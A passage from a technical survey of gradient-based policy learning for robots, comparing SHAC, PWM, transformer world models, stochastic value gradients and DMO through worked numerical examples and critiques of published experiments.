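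The current version also treats the action as fixed when it computes ds′/ds, which leaves out the controller's reaction to a changed state. In the one-number system at θ = 0.4, the true ds′/ds is 0.8, and the equation gives the correct slope, 3.56s. With the action fixed, ds′/ds is 1, and the equation gives 8s, more than twice the correct slope. The value part of the loss pulls the critic back towards the correct slope, so the actual error would be smaller. Opat describes a way to restore the controller's reaction but has not yet tested it.

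On a simulated four-legged robot, JAVE had more stable gradients than SHAC and improved faster early on, but its final performance was not decisively better. Its best run used a horizon of 32 steps, while the other methods that differentiate through the simulator used 16, so part of that run's advantage may come from the longer horizon. Opat considers the ability to use a longer horizon a benefit of the better slopes.

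Chen tried supervising the critic's slope in BlinkMimic and found no gain, and each iteration took twice as long. That test used one training run on a humanoid robot. The two results are compatible if an accurate slope mainly helps early on, or if BlinkMimic's 32-step horizon already makes training depend less on the critic.

### When the true derivatives are out of reach

If a simulator can be reset, a program can measure its Jacobian by finite differences. The program restores a recorded state, changes one state variable or one action slightly, runs one step and compares the outcomes. A humanoid with 29 motorised joints has about 70 state variables, so a full Jacobian takes about 100 extra simulations for each recorded transition. A differentiable simulator returns the same information with less computation. It is then straightforward to fit a model to both values and derivatives, which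 is known as Sobolev training.

Neither option is available on a physical machine, because no one can return it to exactly the same state to try a slightly different action. The derivative has to be estimated from neighbouring transitions in the log. If their actions are too close together, sensor noise hides the effect, as it did with the tiny action in the first section. If they are far apart, the dynamics may be nonlinear between them, and the estimate becomes an average slope. Close neighbours also become rarer as the number of state variables grows.

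The directional-derivative loss also does not solve the problem Brody raised. If every recorded action is −0.4s, the transitions from s = 1 and s = 0.9 differ by 0.1 in the state, 0.04 in the action and 0.08 in the next state. The loss is zero for all three models that prediction error could not distinguish: s′ = s + 0.5u, s′ = 0.8s and s′ = 0.76s − 0.1u.

Even exact derivatives may not be the best for training. Zhang et al. compared methods in dFlex, a differentiable simulator, where they could compute the true gradient. Spectral normalisation made their learned model smoother and its gradient more biased, but the controller learned better because the gradient varied less. On a one-legged hopper, training through the simulator's derivatives took 20 times as many steps to reach a comparable return, and on the half-cheetah it failed. This method backpropagated through whole runs without a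 critic, which may explain part of the gap.

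## PWM and the smoothness of learned models

The dFlex results of Zhang et al. raise the possibility that a learned model can supply better gradients than the physics it imitates. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a design principle, arguing that a world model for gradient-based training should be smooth rather than accurate. The argument starts with contact between bodies, where exact derivatives fail most clearly.

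### Jumps, bends and steep slopes

Suppose a robot throws a ball towards a wall. If it aims low, the ball hits the wall and stops, but if it aims slightly higher, the ball clears the wall and flies on. The distance thrown jumps at the angle that just clears the top, and the slope on either side of the jump doesn't reflect it. The pathwise gradient misses the jump for the same reason it misses the step function in the first section.

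A bend in the dynamics does less harm than a jump. When a gripper closes on a rigid object, its position follows the command until contact and then stays fixed. The slope of position with respect to the command drops from 1 to 0, but the position never jumps. Suh and colleagues prove that pathwise gradients averaged over random actions are still correct in such cases if the dynamics have no jumps or infinitely steep slopes and the cost is smooth.

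Many simulators avoid jumps by replacing them with steep slopes, for instance by modeling a hard surface as a stiff spring. This makes the pathwise gradient correct on average, but it can still be wrong in almost every batch of samples. Suppose the return rises from 0 to 1 over a stretch of actions 0.001 wide, the controller aims at the middle of it, and the action noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The true gradient of the average return is about 4. About 0.4% of the samples land on the slope, where the derivative is 1,000, and the rest have a derivative of zero. With 100 samples, about two thirds of the batches contain no sample on the slope, so the estimate and its measured variance are both exactly zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. The likelihood-ratio estimator, with a baseline of 0.5, gives about 4 with a standard error of 0.3 from the same 100 samples.

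When a gradient misses a jump, training can reach a different solution, not just slow down. In one of Suh and colleagues' tests, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the goal is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Hitting the bar nearer its end transfers more, until the ball misses. Training with the pathwise gradient moved the ball past the end of the bar and could not bring it back, while training with the likelihood-ratio gradient stopped at a safe distance from the end. In a simple tennis game with a 21-parameter controller and 200 steps, the controller trained with the pathwise gradient still missed many balls.

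Stiff contact also raises the variance of the pathwise gradient. In a task where one block pushes another to a target, the pathwise gradient did better than the likelihood-ratio gradient when the contact spring was soft (stiffness 10) but worse when it was stiff (stiffness 1,000).

### Detecting a missed jump

Weighting the two estimators by their variances fails when the samples miss a jump, as the step function showed. Suh and colleagues therefore add a check that lowers the weight on the pathwise estimate until that weight times the difference between the two estimates, plus the uncertainty of the likelihood-ratio estimate, is less than a chosen tolerance.

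*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* repeats these experiments. It confirms that variance weighting fails near jumps, but finds that the tolerance has to be set separately for each task, at values from 0.005 to 100 million. The paper's own test compares the variance of the returns with the variance of the gradients. In the example above, the returns are about half zeros and half ones, so at the test's standard setting the gradient variance must be at least 35 for the function to pass as smooth. The measured gradient variance is zero, so the program uses only the likelihood-ratio estimate. One setting of this test worked for all the contact tasks.

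The same researchers tested the hopper and the ant with contacts 50 and 10 times as stiff as in earlier work. Variance weighting at each step and for each action dimension gave the best results without any check for jumps, and adding Suh and colleagues' check to ordinary variance weighting did not improve it. In these walking tasks, the main problem with contact seems to be noisy gradients rather than missed jumps. Missed jumps may matter more in tasks such as throwing or tennis, where a single contact decides the outcome.

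### SHAC

SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic) is the usual reference method for training through a simulator's true derivatives. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*. It resembles the first Dreamer with a physics simulator in place of the learned model. Each update has four steps:

1. The program runs 64 copies of the robot for 32 steps, starting from where the previous update left them.
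2. It adds up the discounted rewards and the critic's value of the last state.
3. It backpropagates this total through the simulator and updates the controller once.
4. It trains the critic on λ-returns from the same rollouts.

Xu and colleagues also smooth the simulated physics. A spring and damper push overlapping bodies apart, and friction changes linearly through zero when sliding reverses direction, instead of flipping abruptly as in the standard model. These changes are not enough on their own. In a 1,000-step humanoid run, the return was still a jagged function of a single controller weight, and the gradient norm exceeded one million.

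The short window limits this growth, and the critic replaces the later collisions with a smooth learned function. Without the critic, SHAC learned no reasonable controller. Backpropagation over 128 steps without a critic taught the ant to lean forward and stand still. Among windows of 4 to 128 steps, 16 and 32 worked best on the ant.

SHAC's advantage was largest on a model of the lower half of a human body with 152 muscles. SHAC took about 35 minutes to match the reward that PPO reached in more than 10 hours, and after 1.5 hours it had twice that reward. Each likelihood-ratio sample gives only one noisy measure of how 152 simultaneous choices turned out, whereas the simulator's gradient contains a separate derivative for each muscle.

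Several simulators now offer such derivatives on graphics cards. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo and its MJX version, DiffTaichi and NVIDIA's Newton. SHAC still differentiates through every collision inside its window, while PWM also replaces this part with a learned model.

### A ball, a wall and three functions

Georgiev and colleagues first illustrate their argument with a version of the ball-and-wall problem. The ball leaves at a fixed speed and sticks to the wall if it hits it, and the only parameter is the launch angle. They trained two small networks on 1,000 throws at random angles to predict the distance, then searched for the best angle by taking gradient steps on each network. Both searches started from a horizontal throw in the wrong direction.

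The networks had the same size and starting weights but different activation functions, the nonlinear functions between layers. One used ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The other used SimNorm, which splits a layer's outputs into groups and applies a softmax to each, so the numbers in each group are positive and add up to 1.

| Function that the optimiser follows | Model error | Gap from the best throw |
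|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0.0 | 16.85 |
| ReLU network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| SimNorm network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The gap is the difference in distance between the best throw and the one the optimiser found. One passage defines it as a difference in angle, but two angles within a full turn cannot be 16.85 radians apart. The most accurate function gives the worst result and the least accurate gives the best.

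All throws that hit the wall travel the same distance, so the true slope is zero over that range of angles. The ReLU network smooths the jump but adds a local optimum, where the search gets stuck. The SimNorm network smooths the jump enough for the search to continue.

Smoothness is only part of the explanation. The networks also learned from throws at every angle, including those that cleared the wall, while the true derivative describes only the current throw. A real controller mostly collects data near its own behaviour, and if it had never thrown a ball over the wall, no network could have learned that doing so was worthwhile. A simpler way to smooth the problem, which the example omits, is to add noise to the angle and average the true return. In Suh and colleagues' version, the likelihood-ratio gradient did this and found the best throw without a model.

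### The double pendulum

The second example concerns chaos, which makes exact gradients explode. Georgiev and colleagues used 24,000 runs generated by SHAC to train two world models of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. One model learned to predict 3 steps ahead and the other 16. They then replayed the same actions for up to 50 steps in the simulator and both models, and compared 100 sampled gradients from each.

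Georgiev and colleagues measured the expected signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, the sum of its components' squared means divided by the sum of their variances. Gradients through both learned models had lower variance and a higher ratio than gradients through the true dynamics, and the model trained on 16 steps kept its advantage over longer rollouts. They conclude that learned models can give more informative gradients than the true dynamics.

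The ratio measures only how consistent a gradient is, so it does not support that conclusion. In the one-number system with θ = 0.4 and action noise of 0.1, the true two-step gradient has a ratio of about 120. The model with a coefficient of −0.1, whose gradient has the wrong sign, has a ratio of about 4,800 because its predictions hardly respond to the noise. A test of the double-pendulum gradients would have to compare them with the true gradient of the averaged return, or check whether following them improves the return in the simulator.

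### How PWM trains a controller

PWM (policy learning with multi-task world models) uses the architecture of TD-MPC2. An encoder maps the state to a latent state z, a dynamics network predicts the next latent state, and a third network predicts the reward. The model trains on recorded sequences, feeding its own latent predictions back in as inputs. The loss at each step is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoder's output for the real next state, plus an error in the predicted reward. Both the encoder and the dynamics network end in SimNorm, a softmax-based normalization that keeps imagined states bounded. The softmax itself at least halves the distance between any two inputs, although the layers before it can still be steep.

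After this pre-training, the controller learns from imagined rollouts of 16 steps that start from recorded states. As in SHAC, the gradient passes through the whole window, and critics estimate the return beyond it. PWM trains three critics to reduce noise. It also keeps the standard deviation of the actions at 0.24 or above, because the controller quickly stopped exploring without this limit.

The reward network predicts rewards compressed with the same logarithm as in DreamerV3. Georgiev and colleagues do not reverse this compression, so the controller maximises a sum of compressed rewards. This can change which behaviour is best. For example, ten steps with a reward of 1 and one step with a reward of 10 have the same total in the original units, but their compressed totals are 6.9 and 2.4.

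### Results against SHAC and other world models

Georgiev and colleagues compared the methods on five walking and running tasks in dFlex. The table gives the final reward relative to PPO's.

| Task | Action dimensions | PWM | SHAC | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Ant | 8 | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Anymal (four-legged robot) | 12 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
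| Humanoid | 21 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| SNU Humanoid (muscles) | 152 | 1.36 | 1.44 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

PWM beat SHAC on three tasks and lost on two. Georgiev and colleagues say that PWM did not scale well to the muscle-driven humanoid, the kind of body on which SHAC had its largest advantage, and that it is hard to collect enough data for such a body. PWM's average there was still well above PPO's, but its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.56 compared with 0.08 for SHAC. The other two world-model methods did much worse. TD-MPC2 and PWM used the same pre-trained models, so the difference between them comes from how they use a model.

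The comparison with SHAC is less controlled. PWM and TD-MPC2 began with models pre-trained on 20,480 runs per task. SHAC had generated all of these runs, including its best ones, using the simulator's true derivatives. PWM therefore learned to improve on SHAC from SHAC's own data, which is useful but does not show that it would do as well without that data. PWM and SHAC also differ in their critics and exploration.

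A second experiment better isolates the effect of contact. When Georgiev and colleagues made the hopper's contacts stiffer and more realistic, SHAC's reward fell by 48%, while PPO and PWM performed about as well as before. Stiff contact therefore harms exact gradients much more than the gradients of a smooth learned model. A learned model may not be the only remedy, since stepwise variance weighting also handled very stiff contacts on a hopper while using the simulator's own derivatives.

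PWM is also designed to reuse one model across many tasks. With a 48-million-parameter model of 80 tasks, it trained a separate controller for each task in 9.3 minutes, using only recorded data. The controllers scored up to 27% higher than TD-MPC2, which plans before every action. A single controller for all 30 tasks in a smaller set did poorly, so each new task needs its own training run.

### Spectral normalisation

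Spectral normalisation keeps a model smooth more directly than SimNorm does. Zhang et al. explain why smoothness should help by bounding the variance and bias of the gradient with polynomials in the Lipschitz constants of the model and the controller. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The degree of the polynomials rises in proportion to the number of model steps, H. Georgiev et al. summarise the relationship as variance growing with the model's slope to the power 2H. If so, a slope of 1.5 over 16 steps multiplies the variance by about 430,000, and a slope of 1.1 multiplies it by about 21.

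Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For example, a matrix that scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.5 would then scale them by 1 and about 0.17. If every layer is normalised this way and no activation function has a slope above 1, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so it never increases the distance between two inputs. If the network predicts the change in the state, however, the next state is the old state plus that change, so the distance between two states can still double at each step.

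Limiting a learned model's slope causes large errors when the real dynamics are steep. For example, if a 1-kilogram object rests on a floor that the simulator models as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, sinking 1 millimetre deeper gives it an extra upward speed of 0.1 metres per second over a time step of 0.01 seconds. The slope of speed with respect to depth is therefore 100 in these units, and a model with its slope limited to 1 would predict at most a hundredth of the effect. Zhang et al. acknowledge that normalisation adds model error and bias when the real dynamics are not smooth, so the designer has to balance bias against variance.

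Another option is to penalize the model's derivatives during training, as *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) does for a latent model.

### Shorter paths through a transformer

A model's structure can also affect its gradients. Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024) ask in *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* whether the architecture behind language models can solve the problem of long rollouts. A transformer connects each output directly to every earlier input, so a gradient need not pass through all the steps in between. Ma and colleagues compare three kinds of model:

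- A step-by-step model predicts the next state from the current state and action. The gradient from a reward to an early action passes through the Jacobian of every step in between.
- A history-conditioned model predicts the next state from all earlier states and actions. A direct path from the action to the reward exists, but the earlier states are themselves predictions that depend on the action, so every long path through them remains.
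- An action-conditioned model predicts each state from the starting state and the actions alone. Its predictions never become its inputs, so every path from an action to a state passes through the network only once.

Ma and colleagues call the long paths in the history-conditioned model circuitous. They can make a well-behaved transformer give exploding gradients. Suppose the next state has derivative a with respect to each past action and b with respect to each past state. The total effect of the first action on state t is then

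Dₜ = a + b(D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₜ₋₁) = a(1 + b)ᵗ⁻².

With b = 0.1, the effect on state 50 is about 97 times the direct effect a. Ma and colleagues state that the gradient grows like bᴴ, but the recursion in their proof gives this faster growth, so gradients could explode even if b is below 1. This growth is a worst case, since a transformer's attention weights add up to 1, which limits how many past states can have a strong effect at once.

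In the one-number system, the action-conditioned model would be sₜ = s₁ + 0.5(u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁), and the derivative of sₜ with respect to each earlier action would be 0.5, however many steps separate them. For a single attention layer with bounded actions, Ma and colleagues prove that the policy gradient grows no faster than H³. An action-conditioned model can still have exponentially growing gradients if it is a simple recurrent network, and a step-by-step model is mathematically equivalent to such a network.

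Removing the long paths cannot change the derivatives of a perfect model, and this also holds for Song and colleagues' model, which predicts a whole sequence of states in one call. A transformer whose gradient grows at most like H³ therefore cannot reproduce a chaotic system exactly over long rollouts. Its advantage in such systems must come from smoothing, as PWM's does.

### A gradient cut at the controller's input

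The controller also creates long gradient paths, because each action depends on a predicted state. Ma and colleagues block these paths by treating the controller's input as a constant in the backward pass. This removes K, the controller's reaction to a changed state, from the recursion in the first section and leaves only A. The gradient in the one-number example changes from −1.824 to −1.952.

Ma and colleagues found that the cut had little effect on final performance in their tasks. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) made the same change to SHAC, in one line of code, and found comparable performance. The cut could still do harm in an unstable machine with a long horizon. If A is 1.1 and the controller's reaction brings the full factor down to 0.8, the full gradient stays small while the gradient without K explodes.

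### Bounces, pendulums and harvests

In Ma and colleagues' first test, one push sends a block into a wall, and the reward depends on where it ends up after the bounce. The block's velocity reverses instantly, but its final position varies smoothly with the push. Step-by-step and history-conditioned models made errors at the bounce that grew over the rest of the rollout. The action-conditioned transformer predicted the final reward accurately because it did not have to predict the bounce first. This works because the bounce always happens. If a slightly weaker push made the block stop short, the final position could change abruptly, and a smooth model could only approximate that change.

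The second test used a double pendulum, where the action sets the starting angle. Over 100 steps, the true return was too jagged for gradient ascent. The action-conditioned transformer produced a smooth version with the same overall shape, and training through it gave better controllers than training through the other models.

Ma and colleagues tested mainly on eight tasks from Myriad, a benchmark that includes dosing chemotherapy, treating HIV and harvesting timber. Its tasks have one to five state and action variables. The action-conditioned transformer was the only main model that worked reliably beyond 100 steps, and at 500 steps it had the best result on every task. An action-conditioned LSTM, a recurrent network with a protected memory, also did well, so the transformer is not essential.

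Because the longer Myriad tasks divide the same length of time into smaller steps, the action at the start has about the same influence on the end at 500 steps as at 20. Only the chain of calculations gets longer. This makes Myriad a good test of whether a model can avoid needless instability, but not of whether it can cope with a real system whose sensitivity grows with time. The tasks also involve no contact and have far fewer dimensions than a humanoid.

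### Smoothness against accuracy

The strongest evidence for putting smoothness before accuracy comes from Georgiev and colleagues, who trained world models of the ant with three degrees of regularisation: ReLU, Mish (a smoother relative of ReLU), and Mish with SimNorm. The more regularised models had a higher loss but led to a higher final reward, although the controller learned faster at first with the less regularised ones. The same was true for the hopper, Anymal and humanoid.

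However, the loss is not a fair measure of accuracy across these models, because it is largely a distance in the latent space that each model's own encoder creates. A model with a higher loss does not necessarily predict the robot's motion less well. The activation functions also change more than smoothness, since SimNorm limits the range of the latent states. A clearer test would vary a single penalty on the model's derivatives and measure every model's errors in the robot's real coordinates.

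In another experiment, they trained the same architecture for 50,000, 100,000 or 250,000 steps and then trained a controller in each frozen model. PWM needed the better-trained models to reach high rewards, so accuracy probably does matter among models of similar smoothness. The results as a whole support a more limited claim, that it can be worth giving up some accuracy for smoothness when contact or chaos makes the exact gradient too noisy to use.

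Smoothing can also hide the features that decide whether a task succeeds. Suppose a robot earns more reward the further it pushes a cup toward a table edge at 1, but earns nothing if the cup falls. A model that averages the true reward over position noise of 0.1 has its optimum at 0.83, short of the edge. But a learned model might smooth the edge differently and predict that the reward keeps rising until 1.05. The controller would then push the cup off the table. Training on data from the fall can correct the model's error about where the edge is.

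New data will not help if the model is too smooth to fit them. Suppose inserting a peg into a hole earns a reward of 1 but requires a position within a range 0.02 wide, while leaving the peg beside the hole earns 0.2. The same smoothing lowers the peak reward at the hole to 0.08, so the controller learns to leave the peg outside, however many successful insertions the data contain. The walking tasks in the PWM experiments mostly reward forward speed, so smoothing probably affects them less. For simulators with adjustable smoothing, Suh and colleagues suggest starting with smooth contact and making it more realistic as training proceeds. A learned model could follow a similar schedule, with a penalty on its derivatives that weakens over time.

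## DMO and decoupled backpropagation

SHAC takes both the states and the derivatives from a physics simulator, and PWM takes both from a learned model. It is also possible to take the trajectory from the environment or a simulator and only the derivatives along it from a learned model. Nguyen and Widrow, with their truck, and Jordan and Rumelhart, with their performance error, already used real outcomes in this way. Amigo and colleagues call the idea decoupling. Their algorithm DMO (decoupled forward-backward model-based policy optimization) applies it to simulators such as Isaac Gym, which run thousands of robots in parallel but return no derivatives.

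### The errors that real states remove

If the trajectory consists of real states, the ΔP term of the sensitivity formula in the section on DDPPO is zero, because the controller no longer acts from states that the model mispredicted. The reward's slope is also correct, because the program evaluates it at those real states. The errors in the model's Jacobians, ΔM and ΔB, remain.

In Chen's counterexample, only the predictions are wrong, so using real states makes the gradient exact. But removing one error can increase the total. In the one-number system with a coefficient of 0.4, using real states raises the error in the second sensitivity from 0.128 to 0.144, because the ΔP term had partly offset the other terms.

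The main gain comes over longer rollouts, because the model's prediction errors don't compound. The model only has to be accurate one step ahead, at states the controller visits.

### Stochastic value gradients

In 2015, Heess and colleagues turned this idea into stochastic value gradients (SVG), a family of algorithms for neural-network controllers. They had to deal with the model's prediction errors, because backpropagation needs a function that maps the recorded state and action to the recorded next state, and a learned model rarely predicts that state exactly.

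They solved this by giving the model a noise input:

s′ = f̂(s, u) + ξ.

For any recorded transition, the noise that makes the model reproduce it is ξ = s′ − f̂(s, u). In the one-number system, the action −0.4 moves the object from 1 to 0.8. A model with a coefficient of 0.4 predicts 0.84, so the inferred noise is −0.04. With this noise held fixed, the model outputs exactly the recorded next state, and the program can differentiate the model at that transition.

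The noise may also depend on the state and action, for example when a motor shakes more as it pushes harder. The model is then s′ = μ̂(s, u) + σ̂(s, u)ξ, the inferred noise is (s′ − μ̂)/σ̂, and the derivative of s′ with respect to the action is ∂μ̂/∂u + ξ ∂σ̂/∂u. Heess and colleagues kept σ̂ constant in their experiments, so the second term was zero.

Inferring noise makes the calculation consistent but does not correct the model. The −0.04 in the example comes from a wrong coefficient, so it would grow with the size of the action. The method treats it as fixed noise, which leaves the derivative at 0.4 instead of 0.5. This is the ΔB error, which using real states does not remove.

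The same inference works for a controller that adds random noise to its actions. If u = π(s, θ) + ση, the noise behind a recorded action is η = (u − π(s, θ))/σ. An old transition can therefore help train a new controller, because the new controller could have taken the same action with different noise.

The three variants differ in how many model steps the gradient passes through.

| Variant | Model steps in the gradient | Critic | Can reuse old transitions |
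|---|---|---|---|
| SVG(∞) | The whole episode | None | No |
| SVG(1) | One | Value of a state | Yes |
| SVG(0) | None | Value of a state and an action | Yes |

SVG(∞) runs one episode, refits the model and applies the backward recursion for gₜ along the recorded states. It then updates the controller once and never uses that episode for the controller again. SVG(1) replaces everything after the first step with the slope of a critic V. For one recorded transition, its gradient is

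w [∂r/∂u + γV′(s′)B̂] P,

where B̂ is the model's action Jacobian and P is the controller's derivative with respect to its parameters. The weight w is the probability of the recorded action under the current controller divided by its probability under the old one. SVG(0) needs no model, because its critic takes the action as an input and supplies the derivative directly.

### What the SVG experiments showed

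Heess and colleagues compared real trajectories with imagined ones on a task in which a point-like "hand" on a plane pulls a ball by a spring, while gravity and random forces act on the ball. The hand and ball have to reach one of two target configurations, and the only reward comes at the last of 1,000 steps. SVG(∞), which used real trajectories, learned the task easily. An otherwise identical method that ran its rollouts in the learned model made little progress because its prediction errors accumulated. REINFORCE also did very badly.

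Backpropagating through 1,000 learned Jacobians would fail on many robots. The hand and ball have no collisions, which probably kept the gradient usable.

In another experiment, Heess and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the Jacobians by shrinking the model from 20 hidden units per state variable to 10 and then 5. The task was to steer a simulated three-link swimmer towards a goal. SVG(∞) deteriorated badly even though it used real states, while SVG(1) was unaffected. SVG(∞) multiplies together many inaccurate Jacobians over an episode, whereas SVG(1) uses only one.

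SVG(1) also lost less performance than DPG when Heess and colleagues shrank the critic. On a cart-pole, they cut its first layer from 200 units to 100 and 50. DPG relies entirely on a critic of states and actions, whereas SVG(1) also uses a model, which probably carries some of the same information.

SVG(1) also solved several tasks with contact, including gripping a ball, running and two-legged walking. A one-legged robot trained with motor noise of 5% of maximum strength kept its balance with noise of up to 25%. With replay of old transitions, SVG(1) learned fastest on the cart-pole, the five-link swimmer and a reaching task.

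Later work mostly dropped the real trajectories. Amigo and colleagues note that SAC-SVG(H), a successor to SVG(∞), did not use them. They also say they knew of no thorough test of what decoupling contributes.

### The errors that real states leave

Westenbroek and colleagues (2023) worked out how the remaining errors grow. They backpropagate along real trajectories with the derivatives of a simple hand-written physics model. Let Δ be the largest error in those derivatives, T the number of steps and α a bound on how much a small change in the state grows per step. The error in the average gradient is then at most a constant times

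- T²α^TΔ if α is above 1;
- TΔ if α is below 1.

For example, suppose the state grows by a factor of 1.10 per step in the environment and 1.15 in the model. The model then overestimates the first action's effect on state 16 by a factor of 1.9 and its effect on state 50 by a factor of 8.8, even though every Jacobian is evaluated at the correct state.

Their remedy is to stabilise the machine before learning starts. A conventional feedback controller follows a target path, and a neural network learns corrections to the path and the feedback. This brings α below 1 if feedback designed for the simple model also stabilises the real machine.

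The hardware tests used a figure-of-eight course. A small racing car improved clearly after 2.2 minutes of driving, although its model left out drag, motor delays and a steering bias. A four-legged robot improved after 5.9 minutes, although it has 18 degrees of freedom and its model described only its position and heading. These short times partly reflect what the designers supplied in advance, since the robot could already walk and the feedback controller could already roughly follow a path.

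*Same Physics, Different Gradients* also notes that a decoupled gradient may not be the gradient of any objective. The hand in the truck section is an example. Its model rotates directions by 30 degrees, so its corrections spiral towards the target, but the gradient of a cost function cannot circulate around a point. Convergence results for ordinary gradient descent therefore do not automatically apply.

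### How DMO works

DMO combines real states with the short horizon and critic of SHAC. Each round has four steps:

1. The program refits the world model to transitions from a replay buffer. The model is a network with two hidden layers that predicts one step ahead.
2. The current controller runs for 16 steps in each of 64 to 512 simulated robots.
3. The program adds up the rewards and the critic's value of the last state, backpropagates the total through the model's Jacobians at the simulator's states, and updates the controller.
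4. The critic trains on λ-returns from the same simulated states.

In DMO, the critic learns the values of states from the simulator, whereas a rollout inside the model would train it on predicted states, some of which may be impossible.

The swap takes a few lines of code. At each step, the program computes the simulator's next state s and the model's prediction ŝ from the same inputs, then passes on

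ŝ + (s − ŝ),

with the bracket treated as a constant. (Amigo and colleagues write this as a custom function, but the effect is the same.) The value is exactly s. The derivative is that of ŝ, so the gradient flows back through the model to the previous state and action. The bracket is the noise that Heess and colleagues infer.

Amigo and colleagues tested three versions. DMO-BPTT has no critic, DMO-SHAC adds one, and DMO-SAPO also rewards the controller for keeping its actions random, which helps when a task needs exploration. The method needs a reward with useful derivatives. A fixed bonus for not falling, for example, has a derivative of zero, so it can influence the controller only through the critic.

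### Four million samples

Amigo and colleagues compared DMO with other methods on eight tasks, ranging from a one-legged hopper to a robot hand and a muscle-driven humanoid. DMO trained on 4 million simulator steps per task (8 million for one task), PPO on 160 million, and SAC, another widely used model-free method, on 40 million. DMO still reached a higher average score than either and took up to 20% less time. It saved much less time than samples because it also has to train a model and backpropagate through it.

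MAAC, which rolls out in its learned model, scored lower than DMO and took much longer when both used 4 million samples. Amigo and colleagues had strengthened MAAC with parallel data collection and DMO's way of training the critic. DMO was also competitive with SHAC and its extension SAPO, which use the simulator's true derivatives.

The most direct evidence for decoupling is an ablation that keeps the rest of DMO but takes the states from the learned model. On average, DMO's final performance was nearly double this variant's.

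Amigo and colleagues also compared gradients on five tasks in dFlex, where the true derivatives are available. From the same conditions, they computed one gradient with the simulator's states and derivatives, one with the simulator's states and the model's derivatives (the decoupled gradient), and one with both from the model. The decoupled gradient was closer in direction to the simulator's gradient, as measured by cosine similarity, than the fully model-based one was. This is weaker evidence for decoupling than the difference in performance, because the work on PWM suggests that the simulator's exact gradient is not always the best one to follow.

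### A four-legged robot on four legs and on two

Amigo and colleagues also trained controllers for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in Isaac Gym. They could not use SHAC there because Isaac Gym does not provide derivatives. The reward for walking uses quantities that the real robot cannot easily measure, such as its forward speed and the forces on its feet. The model predicts a state of 68 numbers that includes these quantities so that their derivatives are available. The controller receives only 49 numbers that the robot can supply.

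The walking reward gives detailed feedback at every time step, including on foot placement and timing. Good behaviour over 16 steps was therefore close to good behaviour over the long run, and DMO-BPTT worked without a critic. It needed the fewest samples when the batch size was one, which surprised Amigo and colleagues because such small batches usually give poor gradients.

In a harder task, the robot had to rise from four legs and balance on its front two. Only DMO-SAPO explored enough to learn this. Both the walking and the balancing controllers worked on the real robot without further training. Amigo and colleagues show this in videos but don't report success rates.

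### A large model for states, a small one for derivatives

DMO still needs a simulator, and nobody has a good one for many everyday tasks, such as lifting a box by a flexible handle. In their 2026 extension, Amigo and colleagues replace the simulator with a "global" world model, a diffusion model trained on video from the real robot. A much smaller "local" model, the recurrent state-space model of DreamerV3, supplies the derivatives.

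The two models cannot share a state, which DMO requires. On one task, the global model's input was up to 96 frames of 4,096 numbers each, more than 5,700 times the size of the Go2's state. Instead, the global model generates the next frame as an image, the local model's encoder compresses it into a latent state, and the program evaluates the local model's Jacobians at that state. No gradient passes through the global model or the encoder.

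Backpropagating through the global model for a single robot over 16 steps took 45.6 gigabytes of memory and 1.5 seconds, so the 128 parallel rollouts would have needed 128 H100 graphics cards. Backpropagating through the local model took 3.6 gigabytes and 59 milliseconds for all 128 rollouts together.

The extension loses some of the protection that real states provide, because its states come from another learned model. ΔP is therefore zero relative to the global model but not relative to the real robot. The reward is also learned, mostly from human-labelled frames.

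### Results on real robots

In the three tasks, a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block into a set position, a Go2 pushes a cube into a small goal using its own camera, and a Unitree G1 humanoid grasps a box by its handle and lifts it. The trained controllers give commands, such as a walking speed or target positions for the arm joints, 5 or 10 times a second. Existing controllers turn these into motor movements, so the world models did not have to learn how a robot keeps its balance.

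The table gives successes out of ten attempts on the real robot.

| Task | Robot data | Global model's parameters | Decoupled method | PPO in the global model | Imitation of people | Local model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the T | 4 h | 4 million | 9 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Push the cube | 12 h | 1.0 billion | 9 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Lift the box | 20.9 h | 1.4 billion | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

In the last column, the local model supplied both the states and the derivatives, and every attempt failed. This is strong evidence that these tasks need a better source of states. PPO trained in the same global model as the decoupled method but failed on most attempts, even though its learning curves covered 25 to 48 million samples, compared with 4 million for the decoupled method. This supports the use of derivatives.

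The advantage over imitation is less certain. On the box, the difference between 8 and 7 successes is too small to mean anything with ten attempts each. On the cube, the gap is larger than the success counts suggest, because Amigo and colleagues counted an imitation run as a success if the cube came close to the goal, though it never went fully in. The demonstrations also contained a poor way of looking for a lost cube, backing away, whereas the decoupled controller learned to return to the goal area and turn in a full circle until the cube came into view.

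The local model was too inaccurate to supply the states. Over 64 steps on recordings from the G1, its predicted images were further from the real ones than the global model's, and it assigned much higher confidence to its wrong predictions. In one rollout of the cube task, it predicted a cube appearing where there had been none.

Its derivatives were more useful. For the G1, Amigo and colleagues used the gradient through the global model, without the critic's contribution, as a reference.

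| Source of the gradient | Cosine similarity with the reference | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0.52 | 59° |
| States and derivatives from the local model | 0.35 | 70° |
| Local model before it adapted to the controller | 0.08 | 85° |

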